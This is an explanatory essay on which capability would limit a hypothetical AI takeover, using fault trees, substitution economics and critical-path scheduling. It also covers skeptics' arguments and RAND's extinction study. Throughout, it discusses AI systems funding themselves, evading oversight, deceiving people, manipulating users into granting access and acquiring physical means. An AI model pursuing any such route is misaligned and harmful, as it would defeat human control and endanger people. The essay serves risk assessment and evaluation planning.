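# Which missing capability limits an AI takeover scenario?

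## What is a takeover scenario made of, and what does it mean for one part to limit it?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot regain it. An AI system is misaligned when it behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. No takeover has happened, and experts disagree about whether one could. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), some experts consider even human extinction a plausible result. Others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behavior in time.

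Much of the literature uses a broader term, loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar definition, in which there is "no clear path to regaining control". Some official definitions are broad enough to include small mishaps, so Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, sorted scenarios by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. An AI system that deletes a database despite an instruction not to change the code is a "deviation". An AI system that locks administrators out of critical infrastructure until people take the machines offline at great cost is a "bounded" loss of control. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with extinction as the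 main example. Of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues plotted, eight were bounded.

A takeover belongs at the permanent end of that scale, though people could survive one. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, distinguish gaining the power to dominate the world from using it to cause a catastrophe. In a takeover, AI systems also actively work against human oversight. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, contrast this with the passive case, in which people hand over one decision after another until nobody can follow what the machines are doing. Finally, a takeover concerns control at the highest level. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes several levels of control and points out that losing it at a lower level need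 not mean losing it higher up. For example, a company may lose control of its servers while the state can still cut their electricity.

### Why analysts split the scenario into parts

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem when they needed to know how likely a catastrophic reactor accident was but had no long record of such accidents to count. The Reactor Safety Study (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975) broke the accident down into smaller events that engineers could observe, gave each a probability and combined the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take that study as a direct inspiration for modeling AI risk.

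They also explain that the analogy is weak in one respect, because the method assumes analysts can list the ways a system might fail before it fails. This works for a reactor with known parts but works poorly for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. Any breakdown of a takeover into parts may therefore omit a path that nobody thought of.

Barrett and Baum drew one of the earlier breakdowns of this kind for AI. Their scenario starts with an AI system that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, and ends in catastrophe only if six conditions all hold:

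- such a superintelligence is possible
- somebody builds the AI system that starts the process
- containment fails
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail
- it does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on them

If any one of the six conditions is missing, the catastrophe does not occur. Most of them concern goals and human choices more than skill. Bengio and colleagues similarly divide the requirements for loss of control into sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity to do so. The question of which capability is missing concerns the first of these requirements, and means asking what an AI system could not yet do if it were inclined to take over.

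Splitting the scenario into parts also lets researchers test those parts. They can't run a takeover as an experiment, but they can measure whether an AI system copies itself to another server or keeps a secret from its overseers. The *Singapore Consensus* says that the evidence to date concerns particular capabilities like these and does not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

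### A plain scenario with three components

Suppose a misaligned AI system is running on servers that its developer does not know about. A takeover scenario that starts there has three components, each a task or condition that the scenario needs.

1. It must fund itself and obtain computing power. It runs on chips that somebody owns and on electricity that somebody bills for, and it will need more of both as its operation grows.
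2. It must hold to a plan for months while people respond. Cloud companies close accounts, investigators follow payments and officials change the rules. The system has to notice, revise its plan and still be working toward the same end half a year later.
3. It must get physical work done. Disks fail, power lines come down, and software alone replaces neither. How much physical work a takeover calls for is in dispute. At the far end stands what Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR calls self-sufficient AI: systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots, so that they need no human labor of any kind, as she describes it in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

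Fuller accounts add more components, such as deceiving overseers or persuading people, but three are enough to show the logic.

### AND, OR and routes

Engineers draw such a breakdown as a fault tree, a diagram with the final failure at the top and its causes branching out below, joined by gates. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) gives the standard meanings: the event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. A third kind of gate requires a minimum number of the events below it, such as any three out of five.

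Write F for funding, P for holding to the plan and W for physical work. An AND gate joins them:

takeover = F AND P AND W

Now look inside W. The system might operate robots (R), or it might hire people (H) who believe they are working for an ordinary company. Either would do, so W = R OR H. Hiring people is then a substitute for operating robots, meaning another way to carry out the same component. Put this into the first line and it becomes:

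takeover = (F AND P AND R) OR (F AND P AND H)

Each bracket is a route, a set of components that would together produce a takeover. Every component in a route is necessary to it, so one missing component blocks that route. Fault-tree analysts call such a set a minimal cut set. A missing capability blocks the whole scenario only if every route needs it. An AI system that cannot operate robots could not take the first route but could still take the second, whereas one that cannot hold to a plan could take neither.

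A list of dangerous capabilities cannot show which missing one would limit a takeover, because it doesn't identify which ones the takeover requires. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, persuasion and autonomous replication, and graded the quality of the evidence for each. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" based on evidence from systems available up to mid-2025, but acknowledge that they did not model how the eight properties act together. Their grades therefore indicate how well researchers have measured persuasion, for example, but not whether a takeover would stall without it.

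### Thresholds, and the difference between ability and access

Each component has a threshold, the level of a capability at which the system can carry out the component well enough for the route to succeed. That level is rarely perfection. If the servers in the example cost $100,000 a month, a system that earns $60,000 a month falls short, and one that earns $110,000 earns enough. Earning a million would add nothing to this component, though the surplus might pay for help with another. The threshold can also change. A plan that needs fewer servers lowers it, and a vigilant bank raises it by making the money harder to keep.

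Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities an AI system must have to cause loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level any of them becomes critical. For example, researchers disagree about whether a system strictly needs to be able to copy itself to survive on its own in the world. Stix and colleagues add that setting a separate limit for each capability will miss danger that comes from two moderate capabilities together. Statements about how far AI is from a threshold are therefore estimates, because both the current level of the capability and the level required are uncertain.

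An AI system that has a capability may still lack the access or permission to use it. Access means the channels and resources through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a cloud account. Stix and colleagues call these channels and resources affordances. Permission means what the system's operators authorize it to do with them. In their example, an AI system may be able to open and read a social media site but have no permission to post, while another may have permission to post but no way to reach the site. Neither system can post, even if it is capable of writing the post well.

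In the takeover scenario, a system that could run a profitable trading business earns nothing without an account to trade from. The obstacle is access, which a company can grant in minutes, whereas adding a missing capability usually requires further training or better tools. But a sufficiently capable system might remove this obstacle itself. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access and wider permissions.

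### The binding capability

The binding capability, or bottleneck, is the capability for which a realistic improvement would most increase the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds, if the other capabilities stayed the same.

The idea has a well-known counterpart in economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked which of a poor country's many economic distortions a government should tackle first when it cannot tackle them all. They distinguished the size of a distortion (τ), such as the height of a tax, from the direct gain in welfare from reducing it a little (λ). A country may have very high taxes on foreign borrowing and gain next to nothing from abolishing them, because its firms see little worth investing in and so don't need the loans. In that case τ is large and λ is small. Hausmann and colleagues advise tackling the distortion with the largest λ,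 which they call the most binding constraint. They admit that removing one distortion can make another worse, and that economists can seldom predict these side effects. Takeover scenarios have the same complication, since changing one part can affect another. Better planning, for example, reduces the money a plan requires.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turn this idea into a procedure called bottleneck analysis. Assessors hold everything else about an AI system fixed, raise one aspect to its highest plausible level, and ask which new harms become possible. They repeat this for each aspect. The analysis covers access and the condition of society as well as skill, so it can find a limit outside the AI system. In their example, a public that becomes somewhat easier to mislead could suddenly allow AI systems to do great damage with abilities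 they already have.

Three other things pass easily for the binding capability.

A component can be the hardest part of a takeover scenario without limiting it. A fully robotic supply chain, from mine to chip plant, may be the most difficult component anyone has put in such a scenario, but it doesn't limit the scenario if the system can hire people to do the work.

The most dangerous capability can differ from the one that limits a takeover scenario. Skill at breaking into computers may do more harm than any other ability in the example, but if the system can already enter every network its plan requires, getting better at this does not bring a takeover closer.

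The third is the ability on which AI scores lowest. At the start of 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed counting the objects in an image among the tasks that leading systems still struggled with, but no route to takeover in the example depends on it. A low score can also be good enough on a task that matters, since a thief who succeeds once in ten attempts may steal enough. A high score can be too low, since a planner who avoids a fatal mistake on 99 days out of 100 will probably not last six months. A test score therefore means little here until someone compares it with the threshold for that component. Even the weakest link, the component furthest below its threshold, may not be the binding one, because a large shortfall in one component may be quicker to make up than a smaller shortfall in another.

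### Why the answer matters

Forecasts depend on which component is limiting, because a takeover becomes feasible when the last necessary component of some route arrives. Rapid progress on the other components does not bring that date forward. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee, her opponent in the Asterisk debate, thinks it might never come. Their disagreement is central to a forecast that assumes a takeover must wait for self-sufficient AI, but largely irrelevant to one that assumes hired workers would be enough.

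Knowing which part limits a scenario also helps evaluators decide what to test. Their time is limited, and another test of a capability that is already past its threshold will hardly change estimates of whether the scenario is feasible. Wisakanto and colleagues propose bottleneck analysis partly to show which properties of a system deserve the closest scrutiny and where extra safeguards would help. Barrett and Baum hoped their fault tree would show which early events to monitor.

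Those early events depend on which capability is the limiting one. If it is funding, researchers should look for an AI agent that pays its own server bills without help. If it is holding to a plan, they should watch how long agents stay on course when somebody is trying to stop them. If it is physical action, they should watch robots in factories and mines, but also ordinary job sites, where an AI system that hires people might show up first.

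## How can one work out which component is binding?

To identify the binding component, an analyst needs to know how far each component is from its threshold and needs a rule for how the components combine. Two analysts who agree on every measurement can name different binding components if they use different rules. The common rules differ mainly in how much strength in one component can make up for weakness in another.

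### Taking the minimum

The strictest rule allows no making up at all: the outcome equals the lowest component. Suppose an analyst scores each component as a percentage of its threshold, and gives funding 80, strategic coherence (holding to a plan while people respond) 50 and physical action 20. Then

outcome = min(80, 50, 20) = 20

Even if funding rose to 100, the outcome would still be 20. Only progress on physical action raises it, and only until physical action reaches 50, the same level as coherence. Beyond that, the outcome rises only if both improve. Economists use the same idea to explain why the richest countries are so much richer than the poorest. According to *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, trouble at any point in a production chain can reduce output, just as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain.

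The minimum is exactly right when parts work only in fixed proportions. A warehouse with ten robots and enough software to drive a thousand has ten working robots. The minimum is also right when every component is either present or absent. If 1 means present and 0 means absent, an AND gate takes the minimum of its inputs and an OR gate takes the maximum. A system that has money and a plan, but neither robots nor hired people, scores min(1, 1, max(0, 0)) = 0.

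Scores between those extremes are harder to defend, because a percentage of one threshold may not be comparable with a percentage of another. A system that earns half the money it needs might earn the rest next month by running twice as many copies of the same business, while one that stays on course for half the necessary time might need years of further research. The minimum also ignores trades between components, such as using surplus money to hire technicians.

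### Multiplying probabilities

Many components work some of the time. Suppose a scenario has five steps that succeed or fail independently, four of them with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.2. The chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.13

Perfecting the weak step raises this to 0.66, five times as much. Perfecting one of the four strong steps raises it to 0.146, or 1.11 times as much, and even perfecting all four raises it only to 0.2.

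This comparison always picks out the weakest step as binding, because it assumes that people could perfect any of the steps. When the steps are multiplied together, the same proportional improvement to any of them has the same effect on the total. Going from 0.2 to 0.22 multiplies the total by 1.1, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.99. The weak step stands out because it has more room to improve. If the next generation of AI systems could raise it only to 0.21 but could raise one of the strong steps to 0.99, the strong step would be the better candidate for the binding one.

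Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, made this kind of multiplication well known in economics. The name comes from the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, a cheap part among thousands. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, point out that William Shockley had published the same mechanism in 1957 to explain differences in how productive researchers are. Kremer's formula for a firm's expected output is

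E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here n is the number of tasks, k is the firm's capital, α measures how strongly capital affects output, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. Each q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after a worker does the corresponding task. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one item in twenty, or one who always leaves a flaw that takes 5% off the price.

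So the better the other workers are, the more a firm gains from improving the remaining one. Similarly, in the five-step scenario, raising the weak step from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 6.6 percentage points to the chance of success if the other steps stand at 0.9, but only 0.6 points if they stand at 0.5. Progress on a missing capability therefore raises the chance of success much more once the other capabilities are in place.

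Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks do not add up to a good one. These assumptions may not hold for a takeover. An AI system can sometimes retry the weak step. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, which raises the chance for the whole scenario from 0.13 to 0.44. This calculation suits a step like opening an account with one of many banks, where a refusal does little harm, but not a step where the first failure alerts investigators. Errors also compound within one long task, which is why small error rates matter so much for strategic coherence.

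### Allowing some substitution

Between the strict minimum and free exchange lies a whole range, and economists cover it with a single formula, the constant-elasticity function:

Y = (a₁x₁^r + a₂x₂^r + … + aₙxₙ^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, the x's are the amounts of each input, and the a's are weights that add up to 1. The number r determines how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which is near zero when the inputs can hardly replace each other.

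If an AI system has 100 units of cognition and 1 unit of physical capacity, weighted equally, then at r = −1, where the elasticity is 0.5, its output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1.98. The formula is undefined at r = 0, but as r approaches zero the output approaches the square root of 100 × 1, which is 10. The last two columns give the output after doubling each input separately.

| Elasticity | r | Output | Cognition doubled | Physical capacity doubled |
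|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 50.5 | 100.5 | 51 |

The inputs are the same in every row, but which one is binding depends on the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling cognition barely raises output, while doubling physical capacity nearly doubles it. With an elasticity of 1, both raise output equally. With perfect substitutes, doubling the more plentiful input raises output far more than doubling the scarce one. An elasticity below 1 also limits how far increasing one input alone can raise output. At 0.5, with physical capacity fixed at 1, output cannot exceed 2 however much cognition increases.

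Someone who thinks a very intelligent system will find a way around its lack of a body is claiming that the elasticity is high, while someone who thinks intelligence without hands is nearly useless is claiming that it is close to zero. They could agree on every robotics benchmark and still disagree about takeover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about AI research, where a shortage of computing power for experiments is a serious limit only if computing power and AI ability are strong complements, meaning that neither does much without the other.

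Nobody can estimate the elasticity from past takeovers, since there are none. It may not be constant either. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects economic growth, uses one fixed number for how well human and AI labor replace each other, but says the real pattern is probably more complex and changes over time. In a takeover scenario, the elasticity could change quickly. An AI system can easily use cognition and money to get physical work done while people are willing to take its instructions and wages, but if they refuse, the elasticity is near zero.

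### Restrepo's definition of bottleneck work

Economists who study very advanced AI use the word "bottleneck" more strictly. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, and divides that work into two types. Work is a bottleneck if, whenever output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the gain from one more unit of it must also grow without limit. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays modest. Restrepo suggests that bottleneck work may include energy production, logistics and keeping infrastructure running, while supplementary work may include hospitality, crafts and customer support.

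The second half of the definition of bottleneck work makes it broad. In the constant-elasticity formula, the gain in output from one more unit of an input is its weight times (Y/x)^(1/elasticity). If physical capacity stays fixed while output grows, this gain grows without limit at any finite elasticity. Physical capacity is then a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense even if it doesn't stop output from growing. For instance, with an elasticity of 2, 100 units of cognition and 1 of physical capacity give an output of about 30. Raising cognition to 10,000 gives about 2,550, an 84-fold increase with no added physical capacity, even though extra physical capacity has become very valuable.

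A takeover needs only a finite amount of physical work, whereas economic growth has no fixed endpoint. If the threshold in this example were an output of 25, the system with an elasticity of 2 would already have passed it, and physical capacity would not block the route. With an elasticity of 0.5, the system could never pass it by adding cognition alone. Evidence that some kind of work is a bottleneck for growth therefore does not establish that it limits a takeover. To determine that, an analyst has to compare the amount of work required with the amount available.

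In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) show that inputs can be imperfect substitutes without any of them being a bottleneck. In the economy they describe, the value of one more unit of a task never exceeds a fixed amount, however scarce the task is, so growth in any single task is enough to sustain growth overall. They also warn that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals, which would not appear on a list of tasks, might limit growth even after AI can do all the work.

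Restrepo concludes that computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work, but he assumes that computing power keeps growing and that a finite amount of it is enough for any job, including physical ones. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) drops the second assumption for some physical jobs, and in his model people keep doing those jobs.

### The critical path

None of the rules so far contains a date. Forecasters want to know when a scenario becomes feasible, and for this they can give each component an arrival date, the moment it first reaches its threshold. The AND and OR gates then turn into two rules about dates:

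date of a route = latest of its components' dates

date of a scenario = earliest of its routes' dates

Suppose funding arrives in year 2, the ability to hire people for physical work in year 3, strategic coherence in year 4 and capable robots in year 10. The route through hired people opens in year 4, when coherence arrives, and the route through robots opens in year 10. The scenario therefore becomes feasible in year 4, and coherence is the binding component. Changing when robots arrive would not change that date. But if employers had to prove that a human being was in charge, and this closed the hiring route, the scenario would not become feasible until year 10, and robots would be the binding component.

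Project managers have long had a standard method for the general version of this problem. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes it in its *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015). A project's critical path is its longest continuous sequence of activities, and it determines the earliest possible finishing date. Any other activity has some float, also called slack, which is how long it can slip without delaying the whole project. In one of GAO's examples, builders fit cabinets in a kitchen, which takes two days, and in a laundry room, which takes one. The plumbers need both rooms finished, so the laundry room has a day of slack and the kitchen has none. In the takeover example, hiring has one year of slack and funding has two.

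Construction tasks mostly follow one another, while the components of a takeover can develop side by side. Some components do depend on others, though, and then the order in which they arrive is a poor guide to which one is binding. Suppose hiring is impossible, funding arrives in year 2, and a system then needs three years to buy and install its robots. Physical action arrives in year 5. If coherence arrives in year 4, funding is the first of the three to arrive, but it has no slack, because each month of delay in funding delays the robots by a month. Restrepo draws a similar distinction for automation in general. Some work can't be automated until there is an algorithm that can do it, and some isn't worth automating until there is enough computing power. A component arrives only when both conditions are met.

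GAO also warns managers not to confuse "critical" with "important". A dull activity such as staff training can lie on the critical path while an activity everybody worries about has months of slack. The path changes as work runs early or late, so GAO advises managers to watch near-critical activities too.

### When the dates are uncertain

Nobody knows when these components will arrive, so a forecast should give each one a range of dates. In a made-up scenario with a single route and three components, funding is equally likely to arrive in year 1, 2 or 4, strategic coherence in year 1, 2 or 9, and physical action in year 3, 5 or 6. For now, the three arrival dates are independent.

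That makes 27 equally likely combinations. In nine of them, coherence arrives in year 9, later than any other component can. Funding comes last in two of the remaining 18, where it arrives in year 4 and physical action in year 3. Physical action comes last in the other 16.

| Component | Possible years | Average | Comes last in | Years saved if present at once | Correlation with the scenario's date |
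|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 1, 2, 4 | 2.3 | 7% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Strategic coherence | 1, 2, 9 | 4.0 | 33% | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| Physical action | 3, 5, 6 | 4.7 | 59% | 1.5 | 0.33 |

The average date of the scenario is year 6.2. A forecaster who took the average date for each component and picked the latest would have predicted year 4.7, a year and a half too early, because any one of the components may turn out late. Project managers call this merge bias. In GAO's illustration, two tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the chance that both do is 36%. With a third test it falls to 22%. GAO also simulated building a house thousands of times with uncertain durations. The ordinary schedule put completion at February 10, but only about 7% of the simulated projects finished by then, and the expected date was February 25.

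Such a simulation is only as accurate as the ranges people put into it. GAO once applied the method to the construction of a veterans' hospital in Las Vegas that was due to be finished by August 2011. The simulation gave even odds of completion by March 2012. The hospital was ready in December 2011, so GAO was right to expect a delay but overestimated it, even though it could interview experts on the project. People forecasting an AI takeover have much less evidence on which to base their ranges.

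The column showing how often each component comes last gives what project managers call its criticality index. *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks* defines a path's index as the probability that the path takes at least as long as every other path, and an activity's index as the sum of the indices of the paths that contain it. (PERT networks are project diagrams, here with uncertain durations.) Physical action has the highest index, at 59%, compared with 33% for coherence.

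Physical action and coherence delay the scenario by almost the same amount on average, even though coherence comes last only about half as often. Each component's effect can be measured by removing its delay and calculating how much earlier the average date becomes. GAO recommends this procedure for deciding which risks to tackle first, and it is close to the definition of a binding capability. The scenario would arrive 1.5 years sooner on average if physical action were available immediately, and 1.4 years sooner if coherence were. These figures are similar because coherence holds the scenario up for longer when it is last, by 4.2 years on average compared with 2.6 for physical action.

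Averages would have hidden this. If each component had only its average date, at 2.3, 4.0 and 4.7 years, coherence would appear to arrive eight months before the last component, and a breakthrough in coherence would appear to bring the scenario no closer.

Having both physical action and coherence saves 3.9 years, about a year more than the sum of their separate savings, because the lack of one hides part of the other's benefit. GAO therefore removes the most important risk first, then reruns the whole comparison to find the next.

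Someone who wants early warning needs another measure, which is how much the forecast changes when they learn a component's date. If a reliable source reveals when physical action will arrive, the expected date of the scenario moves to somewhere between 5.2 and 7.0, depending on the answer. If the source reveals the date for coherence instead, the expected date moves to either 4.8 or 9. So coherence is the component most worth watching here, although physical action is most often last. The correlations in the table show the same pattern, at 0.90 for coherence and 0.33 for physical action. Williams (1992), in *Criticality in Stochastic Networks*, found the usual measure of criticality often counterintuitive and combined it with a second one called cruciality, the correlation between an activity's duration and the duration of the whole project. *On criticality and sensitivity in activity networks*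 (2000) likewise distinguishes how critical an activity is from how strongly it affects the completion date.

The claim that physical action "is the bottleneck" could therefore mean that this capability will probably arrive last, that speeding it up would bring a takeover forward more than speeding up any other capability, or that its progress is the best guide to the date of a takeover. In this example, the first two are true and the third is false.

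### When one general ability drives all the dates

It is doubtful that AI capabilities arrive independently of each other. If the same improvement in general reasoning makes systems better at earning money, keeping to a plan and controlling robots, these capabilities will tend to arrive early or late together.

In the extreme case, the three components' dates move together completely. They arrive in years 1, 1 and 3 in a fast world, years 2, 2 and 5 in a middling world, and years 4, 9 and 6 in a slow world, with each world equally likely. Each component has the same range of dates as before, but the scenario now becomes feasible in year 3, 5 or 9, which averages 5.7 instead of 6.2. The chance of a takeover being feasible by year 3 changes more, rising from 15% to 33%, because the three components no longer have to be early independently. The chance of waiting until year 9 is one in three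 either way.

GAO's house-building example shows a milder effect. When GAO assumed that delays in related trades tend to occur together, the median completion date moved by only a day, while the date with an 80% chance of completion moved from March 4 to March 9. Most of the tasks run one after another, so their durations add up, and correlation mainly widens the range of the total. But when components develop in parallel, the scenario can't happen until the last one is ready. If their delays occur together, they overlap, which also makes the average date earlier.

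Positive correlation between steps also raises the chance that all of them succeed. Steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have a 0.13 chance of all succeeding if they are independent. If the weakest step succeeds only when all the others do, that chance is 0.2, the weakest step's own probability. Analysts who multiply many probabilities and get a tiny number have often assumed independence without saying so. If all the steps depend on the same ability, the true figure can be much higher.

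Correlation also changes which observations are informative. If the dates are independent, seeing an AI system fund itself in year 1 moves the expected date of the scenario by less than a month. If they are fully correlated, we can conclude from the same observation that we are in the fast world, and the expected date drops from year 5.7 to year 3. Funding is then a perfect early signal, even though it never comes last and speeding it up alone would not make the scenario happen sooner.

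How closely the components move together is an open question, and some links matter more than others. If only funding and coherence are tied, the average date in the example falls only from 6.2 to 6.1. If only coherence and physical action are tied, it falls to 5.8, which is most of the full effect. Planning and running a business both depend largely on reasoning, so a link between them is plausible. Physical action also depends on motors, batteries and factories, which better reasoning improves more slowly than it improves software.

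## How are bottleneck claims argued, and what defeats them?

People who claim that a missing capability blocks an AI takeover have seldom estimated an elasticity or a range of arrival dates. Most give one of four reasons: a takeover without the capability would be self-defeating, AI systems have tried the task and failed, such tasks have always taken a long time, or experts think AI can't do it yet. Each can be a good reason, but it rests on premises that often go unstated.

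### Indispensability

Some plans would destroy the thing they depend on. An AI system that killed the people who run its power stations would soon lose its electricity. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The plan involves killing these people or losing their cooperation.
2. The system still needs electricity afterward.
3. Nothing else can do their work by then.
4. Stored supplies would run out before the plan was finished.

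If all four are true, the plan fails, however capable the system is in other ways.

The indispensability argument doesn't rule out a takeover in which an AI system takes control and leaves people in their jobs. It also fails if the system's goal doesn't require it to survive, since the system can then succeed even if it loses power. Even if the argument is sound today, it may not stay sound, because a system could wait for what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. The argument is therefore strongest against a scenario in which a sudden attack kills nearly everyone while the machines still depend on people.

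### Observed failure

An AI system's failure to copy itself to another server shows that AI can't replicate on its own only if the test measured the right ability, covered all of it and resembled the conditions of a real attempt. Uuk and colleagues call these construct, content and external validity. They graded each study in their review on all three, and none had high external validity.

These gaps weaken negative results as well as positive ones. Only one study was sound enough to support a strong verdict, and it had a negative result on situational awareness, meaning an AI system's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. Two other studies found some evidence that AI systems have this awareness, so Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible" overall. Stricter scoring would have made that "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible".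 The only two studies on autonomous replication had conflicting results.

Realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may never exist, because nobody can responsibly release an AI system onto the internet to see whether it survives there. Uuk and colleagues warn that researchers may therefore find no evidence of an ability that AI systems do have, because they can't safely test for it. The systems covered in their review were also a generation behind the frontier by the time it appeared.

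Small tests also miss rare successes. An AI system that succeeds 5% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of failing 20 independent trials in a row. Given 100 such trials, it has more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

A system's failure on a test is most informative when the testers gave it every tool and permission the scenario assumes, let it try many times, and can explain what stopped it. If a closed account stopped it, for example, the system lacked access, and the test provides little evidence about its ability.

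### Slow history

Skeptics of takeover scenarios often cite how long large engineering projects take. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Skeptics argue that if a takeover requires new weapons or factories, an AI system would also need years, however intelligent it is.

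This argument works only if intelligence can't shorten the delays. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives a reason to think it often can't. New technology depends on physical experiments, and a more intelligent researcher wastes fewer of them but doesn't make each one run faster.

Luuk puts this into a formula. At each step an agent chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability b it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random, in which case it finds a productive hypothesis with probability r. Its total chance of choosing a productive one is

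b + (1 − b) × r

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. An agent with b = 0.9 then succeeds in 91% of its choices, while an agent with b = 0.1 succeeds in 19%, so the first agent finds its next useful result 4.8 times as fast. If productive hypotheses become rarer, the advantage grows but never exceeds a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Luuk also ran simulations in which agents made a long series of discoveries that built on one another. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

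Most of that gap follows from the fixed testing time Luuk built into the model. In the simulation, intelligence affects only which hypothesis is tested next. Real researchers can also run tests in parallel or design one experiment that settles several questions, and a very capable AI system might do both unusually well. The simulation shows what follows if testing time is fixed, but how far it is fixed in a real laboratory is an open question.

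The conclusion is also about fast takeovers, which Luuk defines as taking between minutes and a couple of weeks. Slow experiments are a serious obstacle to a takeover that fast, but a much smaller one for an AI system that has ten years, and no obstacle for a system that can succeed with existing technology.

Other skeptics point out that engineers have predicted a certain capability for decades and it still hasn't arrived. These missed predictions are a reason to expect the capability later than forecast. If past projects took twice as long as planned, a forecast of five years should become ten. But they aren't a reason to expect that the capability will never arrive, and they are irrelevant to whether a takeover needs it.

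### Expert judgment

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI could cause a catastrophe of this kind only if it got much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios cites the International AI Safety Report for the judgment that today's systems can't cause a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* contains the same judgment and cites the same report, so the three sources count as a single expert assessment, dating from February 2026.

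Experts can also agree that something is missing without agreeing on what it is, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A single probability doesn't show this disagreement. Two forecasters may both put the chance of a takeover by 2040 at 5%, one because she believes in a bottleneck and expects robots to be too clumsy, and the other because he expects AI systems to be well-behaved, even though he sees no bottleneck.

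Expertise is also narrow. A robotics specialist can estimate when a robot will be able to repair an electrical substation, but nobody has relevant experience of takeovers to draw on when judging whether a takeover requires such robots. Expert judgment is therefore more useful for estimating how far a capability is from its threshold than for deciding whether the scenario requires it.

### RAND's extinction study

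*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study published in May 2025 by the American research organization RAND, led to one of the clearest claims that a capability is indispensable. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

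They defined the end state strictly. The collapse of society didn't count, only the death of every human being. They also set aside whether an AI system would attempt this and asked whether it could succeed. They then examined three ways in which it might try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's findings on each:

- Nuclear war: the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. A nuclear war would be catastrophic, but people are too numerous and too widely spread for it to kill everyone.
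- Pathogens: the team could not determine whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out. Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that isolated communities would be hard to reach.
- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate change to the climate on a very large scale: the team considered this a true extinction threat, but found it unclear what part AI would play.

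From these scenarios the team drew four requirements. An AI system would need:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the key physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
4. the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

Vermeer writes that an AI system that lacks any of the four properties would fail. He concludes that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult for an AI, but that the idea is not absurd, and that somebody might build a system with all four properties, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits. Instead, he recommends investing in AI safety research and reducing the underlying dangers, for example by cutting nuclear arsenals and improving pandemic surveillance.

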